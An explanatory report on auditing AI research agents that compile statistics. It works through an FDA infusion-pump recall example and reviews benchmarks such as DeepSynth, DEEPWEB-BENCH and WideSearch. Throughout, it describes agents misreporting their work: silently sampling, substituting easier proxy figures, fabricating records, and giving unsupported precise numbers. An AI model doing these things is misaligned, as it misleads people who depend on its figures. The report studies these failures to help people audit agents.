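# Auditing AI research agents that compile real-world statistics

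## How a research agent turns a question into a number

A research agent is an AI system that plans a search, uses tools such as web search and code over many steps, and writes an answer with sources. People often ask these agents for figures, such as a count of incidents, a rate, or a table of companies with a column of prices. Whether a figure is right depends on a chain of small decisions, most of which the reader never sees.

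Companies sell research agents mainly as "deep research" products, and the best-known ones appeared within about four months. Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024 for paying users of its Gemini assistant. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes a routine that later products largely share. The system drafts a research plan for the user to approve or change, searches the web, runs new searches based on what it finds, and after a few minutes delivers a report with links. OpenAI released a product of the same name on 2 February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said a task took 5 to 30 minutes and acknowledged that the system sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey its uncertainty. Anthropic added a Research mode to its assistant Claude on 15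 April 2025. *Claude takes research to new places* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a series of searches that build on each other and end in a cited answer.

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had a research mode by October 2026, when the podcast network TWiT.tv published *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). Microsoft's office software includes a Researcher agent that draws on the web and a user's work files, and can run on several models, including Claude. The agents can also do more than they could at launch. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presents two Google agents that combine the open web with private data and run code, one of them for long jobs such as preparing reports overnight for a team of analysts. ChatGPT users can now edit the research plan, limit the search to chosen websites, interrupt the work and afterwards read a history of what the agent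 did, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Product names change quickly. OpenAI has already withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which gave deep research a visual browser in July 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs people with longer tasks to a product called ChatGPT Work.

### Six steps from a question to a figure

Suppose a hospital buyer asks an agent how many infusion pump recalls there were in the United States in 2025, and what share involved software. An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes an entry for each recalled product. In this report, a record is one row of the data behind a statistic, in this case one recall, and a cell is one value in that row, such as the recall's date or cause. Answering the question takes six steps: fix the definition,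 list the sources, find the records, extract the cells, reconcile the records and remove duplicates, then calculate and report.

Most agents go through these steps in a loop, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls plan, execute and synthesize. A language model splits the question into sub-tasks, runs searches and code to complete them, and writes up what it has gathered. An early mistake carries forward because it shapes what the agent searches for next. Some systems add a second agent to review the draft, but the paper points out that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it checks whether the draft is consistent with that evidence and misses mistakes made earlier in the process.

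Even defining the term takes several decisions. Under the federal rule in FDA's *Device Recall Overview*, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers in violation of the law. Market withdrawals and stock recoveries do not count. Because a correction can leave every device in place, a search limited to products pulled from hospitals would undercount recalls.

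The year of a recall can also be ambiguous. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025) concerns a program that pharmacists use to manage the drug libraries for infusion pumps. The manufacturer, ICU Medical, began writing to customers on 24 November 2025, and the FDA posted the record on 19 December 2025, but the recall number is Z-0965-2026. An agent that took the year from the recall number would put this recall in 2026. It is also unclear whether the recall belongs in the count. The FDA files the product under the code PHC, for infusion safety management software, whereas the Medfusion syringe pump in FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medfusion* (2020) has the code FRN, for infusion pumps. But the software fault could cause a pump to deliver too much or too little of a drug. An analyst could defend either including or excluding the recall, as long as they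 apply the same rule to every record and tell the reader what it is.

The typical error at this step is proxy substitution, in which the agent answers with a different, easier quantity than the one asked for and doesn't say so. In an invented example, an agent asked for the number of infusion pump recalls in 2025 finds a trade article that counts 14 in Class I, the FDA's category for the most serious hazards. It reports 14 recalls without telling the reader that Classes II and III are left out. Real cases are similar. In *Deep Research Bench*, a test of agents on web research tasks, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) warn that agents meet many credible-looking numbers that are old or defined slightly differently. They saw one model of that period, Gemini 2.5 Pro, take the wrong economic statistic from a document that also contained the right one.

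The agent next lists its sources, and even official ones differ in what they cover. The database behind FDA's *Medical Device Recalls* covers recalls that the FDA has classified since November 2002. Since January 2017 it may also include corrections and removals that a firm has begun but the FDA has not yet reviewed, so some rows may not be recalls in the legal sense. Recalls handled by the FDA's center for biological products are on another page. An agent that skipped the database and worked from press releases, which are easier to find with a search engine, would undercount recalls. The FDA seeks publicity only where it believes the public needs a warning of a serious hazard, so many milder recalls would be missing. The software share could be too high or too low, depending on whether software faults are more common among serious or mild recalls.

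The agent needs to find every row that meets the definition, but the search form can make this difficult. FDA's *Enforcement Report Information and Definitions*, the guide to the agency's weekly recall listing, includes only one date among the search criteria, the date of classification. A search for 2025 therefore leaves out any recall that the FDA has not yet classified. It also includes recalls that firms began in late 2024 and the FDA classified in January 2025.

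An agent also has to decide when to stop. Silent sampling means covering only part of the items asked about and reporting the result as if it covered all of them. Suppose a search for a year's infusion-pump recalls returns 63 results over several pages. The agent opens the first 20, finds software faults in 8, and writes that 40 percent of the year's recalls involved software. Sampling is a legitimate method when the sample is random and the report states its size, but the first 20 search results are not a random sample, and the reader does not know that the agent sampled at all. Bosse and colleagues found an extreme case in the logs they read (the stored sequences of an agent's searches, page visits, code and tool results). GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had to add up a series of numbers, but it found one of them and reported it as the total. Newer models in the same test also tended to stop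 as soon as they could when the prompt was short.

The agent then extracts the cells from the open records. For the software share, it needs the field that gives the cause determined by the FDA. Searching the manufacturer's stated reason for the word "software" would miss both of the records above, because the reason given for the Medfusion recall is inaccurate delivery after an interrupted dose, and for LifeShield it is a review option that stopped working as expected. The wording in the FDA field also varies. It is "Software design" for the Medfusion pump and "Software Design Change" for LifeShield, so a script that accepts only the first label misses the second recall.

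During extraction, an agent can also fill a gap in the data with a fabricated record, meaning a record, value or source that it presents as found but that nothing it retrieved contains. The term does not imply intent. For example, if one recall page fails to load, the agent's table might still have a complete row for it, with a recall number in the right format, a date in March and the cause "Software design". A reader skimming the table would not notice the row because it would look like the other rows. Bosse and colleagues saw a related error in o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, which searched repeatedly for the identifier of a government document that did not exist.

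Reconciling the records means deciding which rows describe the same thing. The FDA assigns an event ID to each recall event and a recall number to each recalled product, and it notes that one event may include several products. Counting products instead of events changes the count and can change the share even more. In an invented example, three of ten events are due to software, and every event covers one product except one software event that covers five. The software share is then 3 in 10 (30 percent) by event and 7 in 14 (50 percent) by product. Either figure is correct under its own definition, but an agent makes an error if it mixes the two, for instance by taking some rows from a list of products and others from a list of events. An agent can also wrongly merge separate recalls if it combines all rows with the same manufacturer and month.

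Calculating and reporting is the shortest step, but errors here can still produce a misleading figure from good data. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Impella CP Smart Assist* (2024), which concerns a heart pump, lists the cause as "Under Investigation by firm", with a footnote that causes may change until the recall ends. In another invented example, an agent finds 40 recalls, of which 12 involved software, 22 had other causes and 6 are still under investigation. The software share is between 30 percent (12 in 40) and 45 percent (18 in 40). If the agent drops the six unknowns without saying so and divides 12 by 34, it will report 35.3 percent. This is unsupported precision, which means giving an exact figure where the sources support only a range or no figure. The agent should report the range with the date of the search. Where the sources support nothing, it should abstain, which means stating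 that the figure is not available.

### Why compiling is harder to check than looking up

Some questions that sound like this one need far less work because someone has already published the number. Bosse and colleagues separate the task of finding a published number from those of deriving a number, listing all members of a class or compiling a dataset. Their example of a published number is the FDA's total for Class II device recalls. The reader can open the cited page and see whether it states the figure (a "support check" in later sections).

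No such page exists for a compiled figure. The total rests on dozens of pages, and a reader who opens every one may find that each supports its row exactly, while the total is still wrong because the agent missed some recalls or counted one twice under two valid web addresses. Bosse and colleagues describe knowing when a list is complete as a basic challenge of such tasks. Their example is pathogen leaks from laboratories, where nobody is sure of the true number. People can spend hours or days on a list like that and still be unsure whether they have missed something.

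Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each cell right 98 percent of the time, a table of 40 records with four cells each will contain about three wrong cells on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 160 cells are right is about 4 percent. A count can still be roughly right with a few wrong cells, since some do not affect it and others cancel out. It is much less likely to be right when the errors all point the same way, as they do when a search form drops every unclassified recall.

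A reader would need provenance, the recorded path from a published figure back through calculations and records to the sources. Rasheed and colleagues argue that tracing this path is now the main burden of using these systems, since the report itself takes only minutes to produce. They add that a log helps only in part, because it shows what the agent did without linking each claim to its evidence.

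### Precision, coverage and F1

To put a number on such errors, a tester compares the agent's list with a reference set, a list or table known to be correct and complete. Precision is the share of the items in the agent's dataset that truly belong there and are correct. Coverage, which computer scientists usually call recall (an awkward word in this example), is the share of the items that truly belong in the dataset that the dataset contains. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

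F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose there were ten recalls of some type of device in 2025, and the agent returns eight records. Six are correct, and the other two are recalls from 2024. Precision is 6/8, or 75 percent. Coverage is 6/10, or 60 percent. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67 percent.

The agent missed four recalls, but its count of eight is only two short because it also includes two wrong entries. In general, the reported count equals the true count multiplied by coverage and divided by precision, here 10 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 8. The count is too low when coverage is lower than precision and too high when coverage is higher. If the two are equal, the count is exactly right, even if half the records are wrong. F1 stays the same when precision and coverage swap values, so an F1 of 67 percent does not show whether the agent counted too many recalls or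 too few.

The software share can be much further off than the count. Suppose five of the ten true recalls involve software, and three of those five are among the four the agent missed. If neither of the stray recalls from 2024 involved software, the agent's table has two software recalls out of eight, so the agent reports a software share of 25 percent instead of 50 percent.

Outside a test there is usually no reference set, so someone has to estimate what is wrong and what is missing. A buyer who checks whether "eight recalls, 25 percent due to software" looks right will probably accept it, because neither figure looks odd. An auditor has to estimate how wrong the figures could be, and in which direction.

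## Tests scored against known answers

Three tests that score research agents against a reference set closely resemble the work of compiling statistics. Agents scored poorly on all three, but each test uses different scoring rules, so 33 percent on one does not necessarily mean better work than 9 percent on another.

Bosse and colleagues at the research company FutureSearch published Deep Research Bench, the oldest of the three, in May 2025. It has 89 tasks, about 40 percent of which come from work for the company's clients. In 18 tasks the agent has to find a published number. It gets the mark only if the number is right, a quoted passage supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one the testers used. In ten others it has to work out a number that nobody has published. For tasks that call for a list or a dataset, the testers compare the agent's rows with their own and calculate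 coverage or F1.

The live web makes such a test hard to repeat. The right answer can change when new data appear, and a hard question becomes easy once somebody publishes the answer. Bosse and colleagues therefore saved copies of web pages, typically about 15,000 for each number-finding or dataset task, and built a search tool that returns only those copies, so an agent tested a year later searches the same pages as earlier agents. For about a quarter of the tasks, they took the answer from detailed research already online and blocked the page it was on, so the agent had to redo the work.

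An archive of saved web pages may leave out some that would mislead an agent, because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, it is easy to predict which pages lead to the right answer but hard to predict all the misleading ones. In practice, most agents did slightly worse on the saved pages than on the live web. The best result in the test was 0.51, scored on the live web by an agent running on OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.46 on the saved pages. The testers estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some reference answers are matters of judgement and the grading contains errors. They think a capable researcher with plenty of time would reach that level.

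These scores are out of date, since all the models are from early 2025 or before. But the testers noticed two problems with commercial research products that a user could still check for. Some products made up an answer without doing any research when the question and the required output format were in the same prompt. One product found 19 links but included only 17 when the testers asked it to reformat its answer. An agent can therefore lose rows after it has finished searching, and the loss would be hard to notice in a long table.

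### Two harder tests from 2026

*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSynth, a set of 120 questions built mostly from official statistics. One question asks how many months of negative net migration New Zealand had in each year from 2001 to 2020. The agent has to find the monthly figures, count the negative months and return 20 numbers. Another asks for the average annual change in Swiss rail freight between 2008 and 2024, split into domestic transport, imports, exports and transit. Sixteen experts prepared the questions, spending about five and a half hours on each. They kept a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer.

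OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a version of o3 built for research tasks, had the highest F1 at 8.97 percent, with a precision of 7.73 percent and a coverage of 10.69 percent. It got every value right on 3 of the 120 questions, or 2.5 percent. GPT-5.2-Pro, a newer model that the testers ran without search tools, had almost the same F1 (8.70 percent) but got every value right on 6.25 percent of the questions. That would be 7.5 questions out of 120, so the figure probably averages several runs or covers fewer questions.

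These scores are very low partly because a value counts only if both the number and its label match the reference exactly. Paul and colleagues give an invented example in which the correct answer is 4.5 for India, 7.8 for China and 10.5 for the U.S. An agent that answers 3.6, 8.7 and 10.5, and writes "United States" instead of "U.S.", scores zero even though its third number is right. The testers also had a language model judge the answers more leniently, and under that method the same answer gets full marks, although its figure for India is 20 percent too low. The judge's instructions allow a difference of up to 5.5 percentage points, more than India's entire value. Exact matching is therefore too strict and the judge too lenient, but even with the judge, o3-deep-research scored only 17.5 percent.

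Agents did worst on questions about Africa. All four systems in the regional comparison had an F1 of zero there, while o3-deep-research scored 10.83 percent on European questions and 12.70 percent on Asian ones. Only about ten questions concern Africa, and results for such small groups are erratic. On about six South American questions, o3-deep-research scored 25 percent and the other three systems scored zero. Still, Paul and colleagues plausibly attribute the low scores to the models having seen less material about these places in training. An auditor has good reason to check figures about them more closely.

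Running an agent several times and keeping its most common answer does not solve the problem. Paul and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 five times on each of a smaller set of questions. At least one run succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 5 percent.

DeepSynth questions usually need a handful of numbers, while *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) has agents fill in whole tables. Each of its 100 tasks is a table with eight rows, usually companies in one industry, and eight columns, for a total of 6,400 cells. A table on Chinese electric car makers, for example, has columns for annual deliveries, gross profit per vehicle and exposure to European Union tariffs. In every task, one column needs only a figure stated in a primary document (retrieval). Four need a calculation from several published figures (derivation),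 and two need a projection or a what-if estimate (reasoning). The remaining column tests how the agent handles sources that conflict or don't give the figure (calibration).

The correct answer for some cells is "not available". For example, Qualcomm does not disclose the gross margin on its Cloud AI 100 line of chips, and no authoritative research firm has published an estimate. An agent gets a full mark for answering "not available" and giving a reason, half a mark for a wide range with an explanation of the method, and nothing for an exact figure. In the test, Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the margin was not available, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40 to 55 percent, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reported 52.3 percent based on a blog post.

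Cells with an exact reference answer can also earn partial credit. An amount of money earns a full mark if it is within 10 percent of the reference, and half a mark if it is further off but has the right sign and direction. Attempts of marginal relevance earn a quarter mark. A score therefore doesn't show what share of the cells were correct. An agent could score 33 percent by getting a third of the cells right and earning nothing on the rest, or by earning half a mark on two-thirds of them and nothing on the rest.

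GPT-5.5 had the best score, 33.37 percent, so at most a third of its cells can have been fully right. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 31.84 percent, and Kimi K2.6 was the weakest of the nine models with 16.79 percent. Scores varied much more by topic than by model. Averaged over the nine models, they ranged from 14.67 percent on mortgage investment trusts, which report their finances in inconsistent ways, to 83.07 percent on luxury goods. An agent that has produced a good table about one industry may therefore do badly on another.

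These results are for models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 came out that April, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November, so current agents may well do better. But a higher score could also come from training on the reference answers, which Xie and colleagues have published. They warn that such training would make the test much less useful. FutureSearch keeps most of its questions private for the same reason.

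### Where the errors come from

To find out why agents failed, Xie and colleagues had two people sort 500 failing cells by type of error. One type, silent source choice, means picking one of several conflicting figures without mentioning the conflict. For example, MiniMax M2.7 found two authoritative sources that disagreed about the carmaker XPeng's average selling price, and it used the higher figure without mentioning the other. Another type, incomplete derivation, means finding the right inputs but making a mistake in the calculation. A third, scope drift, presumably covers answers about the wrong period, product or part of a company, which would make it the closest match to proxy substitution.

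| Type of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete derivation | 31% | 24% |
| Unsupported precision | 22% | 38% |
| Silent source choice | 18% | 14% |
| Scope drift | 15% | 12% |
| Retrieval gap (did not find an available source) | 14% | 12% |

The most common failure was unsupported precision among the weaker models and faulty calculation among the stronger ones. Each column adds up to 100 percent, so when one type of failure becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if their counts stay the same. The difference therefore doesn't show that stronger models calculate worse.

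Xie and colleagues conclude from the table that retrieval is not the bottleneck, but their own scores make that doubtful. GPT-5.5 scored 37.84 percent on the retrieval column, where the agent only has to report a figure that a document states, and 32.55 percent on the derivation columns. If calculation were the main difficulty, the difference should be much larger. Only one column in eight tests retrieval, and that column accounts for about 12 percent of the marks GPT-5.5 lost. This design may partly explain the small share of retrieval gaps in the table.

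The agents also searched very little. Xie and colleagues allowed 200 tool calls per task, where a call is one search or one opened document, but the models averaged between 25 and 42. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 25 calls, including searches, to fill 64 cells, whereas the testers' reference answers for a task cite about 22 different web addresses. An agent that stops early and estimates the missing figures has a retrieval problem, but an annotator who sees only an exact number with no support might classify the error as unsupported precision.

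Paul and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about DeepSynth, blaming retrieval for most of the low scores. They read 32 failed attempts by an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1. The agent did not reach the right source in 15 attempts and drew a wrong conclusion from the right information in 16 (an attempt could have more than one kind of error). In one attempt, the agent found the correct website, failed to get the right data out of its database form, and then tried to download a file from an address that did not exist. An agent could easily have the same trouble with the FDA's recall search.

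Paul and colleagues also scored the intermediate steps of 40 tasks. Three models scored between 3 and 12 percent on the first two steps, in which they gathered data, and close to zero after that. When one step failed, the next failed at least 91 percent of the time, and the researchers infer that early retrieval errors make the later steps fail. This is weak evidence, because if almost every step fails, a failure will usually follow a failure whether or not one causes the other. Two of the three models also had no access to the web, so their retrieval steps could hardly have succeeded. The final answers scored 17 to 20 percent, higher than any of the steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents never recover.

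The two tests probably disagree partly because they use different material. Company reports are mostly text or PDF files, which an agent can read once it has found them. National statistics are often in databases and interactive tables. GPT-5.2, the one model in the step-by-step test that could search the web, often identified the right database and even the download link, but its tools could not open the spreadsheet or load the table. DeepSynth is the better guide for a question like the infusion pump count, where the data are behind a search form.

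Newer models still make many mistakes even when they don't have to search. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported results on GDP.pdf, a test in which models are given long professional documents and answer questions about them. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 33.2 percent of tasks fully correct. This score makes the model look less accurate than it is, because a task counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total. If each task had about 13 criteria and the errors were independent, a model that met 92 percent of the criteria would get only a third of the tasks fully right.

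### Guessing and abstaining

The instructions given to an agent affect how often it invents a figure. Xie and colleagues told agents that "not available" was an acceptable answer and that they should not make up precise numbers, but unsupported precision was still the weaker models' most common failure. Paul and colleagues told agents that there is always an answer and not to leave answers incomplete. An agent given those instructions has nothing to gain by abstaining, so low precision on DeepSynth may partly reflect guesses that the prompt encouraged. Most people who ask for a statistic don't tell the agent whether it may abstain.

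For models from late 2026, the best evidence on guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

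Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a large drop in guessing, from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear that guessing became more common again with GPT-6.2, because its 59 percent may not be comparable with the 51 percent. The test had 6,000 questions in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but the version in use in November has 3,000.

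A low guessing rate does not make a model reliable. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard from Artificial Analysis was 1 percent, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The best accuracy on the same leaderboard was 67 percent, by Claude Fable 5.1. To find out how many wrong answers a user would see, one has to combine the two measures:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

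Suppose model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, while model B answers 20 percent correctly and guesses wrongly on 30 percent of the rest. Both give wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions. But model A gives more correct answers, so about 28 percent of the answers it offers are wrong, compared with 55 percent for model B. Model B's answers are therefore less trustworthy, even though it guesses about half as often on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

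Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as a test without tools, so the models had no web search and had to answer from memory. A research agent can look things up, so it should less often have to rely on memory alone. It does when a page does not load or a company does not disclose a figure, and the test results suggest that many models would then be inclined to supply an answer anyway. The test does not measure how often they would do so after a search. The Qualcomm example is closer to that situation, because all three models had run similar searches and differed only in what they did when they found no authoritative figure.

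### Errors in the tests themselves

A score also depends on whether the reference answer is right. One of the examples that Xie and colleagues print to explain their test contains figures that do not fit together. The cell asks for the gross profit per vehicle of BYD, a Chinese carmaker. The correct method is to multiply the revenue of the car business (602 billion yuan) by its gross margin (20.2 percent) and divide by the number of vehicles delivered (4.27 million):

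602 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 28,500 yuan

Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 found these inputs but applied the margin to the revenue of the whole company, 777 billion yuan:

777 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 36,800 yuan

The mistake makes the result about 29 percent too high, but the paper puts the mistaken result 34 percent below its reference answer of 38,200 yuan, with an accepted interval of 35,000 to 42,000. The mistaken result actually falls inside that interval, while the correct one falls well outside it. The stated revenue and deliveries would give 38,200 yuan only if the margin were about 27 percent.

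The mistake may be confined to the write-up. Xie and colleagues say that two other models used the right revenue and received full marks, which could not have happened with the printed reference. If the dataset also contains 38,200, models get credit for making the error that the example is meant to illustrate. The project's final audit was supposed to check every calculation for consistency. The arithmetic is correct in another printed example, on BYD's exposure to European tariffs, but two examples are too few to estimate how many of the 6,400 reference answers are wrong. AA-Omniscience could have similar errors, since an AI agent wrote its questions from academic and industry sources. A model that answers correctly when the reference answer is wrong appears to be guessing.

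The marking rules can also favor a vague answer over a precise one. If the reference answer is a range, an agent gets full marks when its own range covers at least 80 percent of the reference and it explains its method. The general rule doesn't limit how wide the agent's range can be. For the change in XPeng's average selling price, the reference is a fall of 3 to 8 percent. Under the general rule, an agent that answered "between a 50 percent fall and a 50 percent rise" and explained its method would get full marks, while one that answered "a fall of 5 percent" would get none.

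Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade all the answers and compared its grades with those of two people on 200 cells. Agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disagreements concerned ranges, and agreement was above 0.90 for exact figures and "not available". This is high enough to show that scores were low overall, but the ranking is less certain because GPT-5.5 also came first among the models it graded, by only 1.5 points. Xie and colleagues respond that it did not come first on every task, which makes strong favouritism unlikely but does not rule out a small advantage.

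Limits on time and tools probably lowered the scores. Agents had 30 minutes for each table, and any cell empty at the end scored zero. They could search, read web pages and extract text from PDF files, but they got no text from scanned documents. They also had no tool for running calculations, although half the columns needed a derivation. Commercial research agents can often run code and should make fewer arithmetic errors, though code would not have stopped GPT-5.5 from choosing the wrong revenue figure.

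The tests are also easier than real work in other ways. Paul and colleagues dropped sources that contradicted other verified references, and Xie and colleagues state the period, unit and definition for every column. An agent in these tests does not have to decide whether a software recall counts as a pump recall, or which date determines its year, so the scores are weak evidence about proxy substitution at that first step. Xie and colleagues also supply the eight names in each table, so the agent cannot leave out a company or add one that does not belong. It could make either mistake in tests such as WideSearch, where it has to find the rows itself.

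## Tests of whether the agent found every item

In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 requests based on questions from real users, half in English and half in Chinese. Each request specifies the columns of a table, and the agent has to find the rows. One request is for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows, but the request doesn't include that number, so the agent has to judge when the list is complete.

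Each table gets three scores. Cell F1 compares individual values with the reference table. Row F1 counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is right. The success rate counts a table as a success only if it matches the reference exactly, with no row missing and none added.

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best success rate was 5.1 percent, for a group of cooperating agents running on OpenAI's o3, and most systems were near zero. The abstract of the conference version, *WideSearch* (Wong, 2026), gives 7 percent for the best system. Ten people, each working alone with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got only 4 of 20 tables entirely right. A single wrong venue fails the Taylor Swift table, which has 2,665 cells, so cell and row F1 are better guides to how useful a table would be.

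The result that matters most for silent sampling is that coverage was lower than precision in every setup. For the o3 group, cell precision was 67 percent and coverage was 55 percent. At those rates, the tables were about a fifth too short. (This is only approximate, because both figures are averages over many tables.)

OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a set of newer runs by a company that gives developers access to many AI models, includes an example of such a table. The task was to list and verify every abortion clinic operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California. There were six. The agent, which had the smallest search budget in the test, returned a table of three, with counties, addresses, phone numbers and Saturday hours. Fourteen of its 15 cells were right, so precision was 93 percent, but the full table has 30 cells, so coverage was only 47 percent. A reader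 who checked every row against its source would have found one wrong entry for Saturday hours, but not the missing clinics. The three listed clinics are all in the city of Fresno. Judging by their names, the other three are in Madera, Merced and Tulare.

### Results from 2026

WideSearch scores rose sharply in 2026. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a cell F1 of 84 percent in OpenRouter's runs and got 21 of 100 tables entirely right, although it could read only excerpts from search results. An agent that can open whole pages should do better, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But the questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that models may have memorized some of the material.

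In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a higher success rate, 38.5 percent, for a system of the same name. One model split each request into parts, and up to ten others worked on the parts at the same time, with a shared document showing what each had found. Before the test, the researchers ran the system on 20 practice requests, compared its tables with correct ones, and stored written advice on how to split up similar requests. Without this advice, the success rate fell to 7 percent, so the way an agent divides a request matters a great deal. But the researchers made the practice requests by changing details of benchmark tasks, such as the time range, so a user with an unrelated question should not expect the same success rate.

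| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Tables entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of agents on o3 (2025) | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| One person working alone (2025) | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| Web2BigTable (April 2026) | 80.1% | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search excerpts only (August 2026) | 84.0% | not given | 21.0% |

*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists Web2BigTable with a cell F1 of 73.8 percent, lower than originally reported, and a row F1 of 54.5 percent, so Web2BigTable's scores may be hard to reproduce. The paper's own system, SearchOS, reached a cell F1 of 80.3 percent. Precision was still higher than coverage for all six systems compared, in one case 82.9 percent against 70.2 percent. Agents in 2026 therefore still tended to return tables that were too short.

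Agents appeared to find items more completely in a Korean version of the test. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) had 20 agents fill in 228 tables. One table lists the winner in each of 17 provinces in two rounds of local elections, with the winner's party, age and vote share, for a total of 34 rows. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8 percent for finding the right rows, but its row F1 was only 53.7 percent, and 19.3 percent of its tables were entirely right. Jeong calls the first score Item-F1. Wong and colleagues use the same name for their cell score, but Jeong's covers only the names that identify each row, such as the province and the election. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 percent on the other cells.

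On this test, agents rarely left out rows without also adding wrong ones. In a separate analysis of row-finding, Jeong reports 85 percent precision and 86 percent coverage for GPT-5.5. But the test is weak evidence about silent sampling because of how Jeong built it. One agent compiled each reference table, and Jeong kept the table only if a second agent, starting from the question alone, found nearly the same rows. This check removes lists that agents find hard to complete, and it cannot catch an item that both agents missed. The tables are also short, with 8 to 46 rows. Many cover sports seasons, for which the full list of teams is easy to find, whereas many of the things people want to count have no comparable published list.

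Jeong also concludes that neither more searching nor more spending closes the gap between finding rows and completing them. Qwen3.6-35B searched the most, with 66 tool calls per table compared with 33 for GPT-5.5, but its row F1 was only 16 percent. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per table, almost four times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose row F1 was only nine points lower. However, these comparisons are between different models, and a weak model may search a lot because its searches keep failing.

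OpenRouter kept the model the same and changed only the search budget. With the Perplexity search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13 of 100 tables entirely right when limited to 1 turn and 21 when limited to 25. Its cell F1 rose from 79.8 to 84 percent, and it also rose with the other three search engines. Users can therefore expect somewhat better tables from a larger budget with the same model, though most tables will still contain a mistake or a gap.

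### From cells to rows

Row scores are lower than cell scores partly because of simple arithmetic. If a row has ten cells and each is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole row is right is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Four rows in ten would then contain an error.

An F1 of 95 percent does not mean each cell has a 95 percent chance of being right. Suppose an agent misses one row in ten but fills in every cell of the other rows correctly. Precision is 100 percent and coverage is 90 percent, so cell F1 is about 95 percent. Row F1 is also about 95 percent, because every row the agent returned is right.

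Errors are also rarely independent. The average row in Jeong's test has 3.4 cells to fill in besides its name. If GPT-5.5 got each of them right 74.3 percent of the time independently, only about 36 percent of the rows it found would be entirely right. Its row F1 was much higher, at 53.7 percent, partly because narrow tables count as much as wide ones in Jeong's average and probably also because errors are concentrated in the hard tables. Fewer rows can also be right than independence would predict. If one column out of ten is wrong half the time and the others are always right, 95 percent of cells are right but only 50 percent of rows. An auditor who wants to know how many records are usable should therefore check whole rows.

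### The missing Ebola sequences

*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, shows how missing records can change a conclusion drawn from biological data. Luebbert's team asked Claude Sonnet 4 for genome sequences of the Ebola virus from people in Africa, collected between January and 20 June 2014. A manual search with the right filters on NCBI Virus, a US government portal, finds 266. The team gave Claude the same prompt three times, along with web search and the ability to run code, and it returned 106 sequences, then 15, then 5.

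The team used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. Mutations build up in a virus over time, so software can compare the sequences and estimate the date of their most recent common ancestor. The full set gave January 2014. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which was more dangerous because it looked plausible. That set contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began.

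Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and newer models do much better. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind Luebbert's article. It ran 120 such queries three times each and scored whether the agent returned exactly the right count. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 16.9 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 83.2 percent and GPT-5.5 in 91.3 percent. GPT-5.5 gave almost the same count each time, even for queries it got wrong. Repeating the question and comparing the answers would have exposed the problem with Claude Sonnet 4 but caught few of GPT-5.5's errors.

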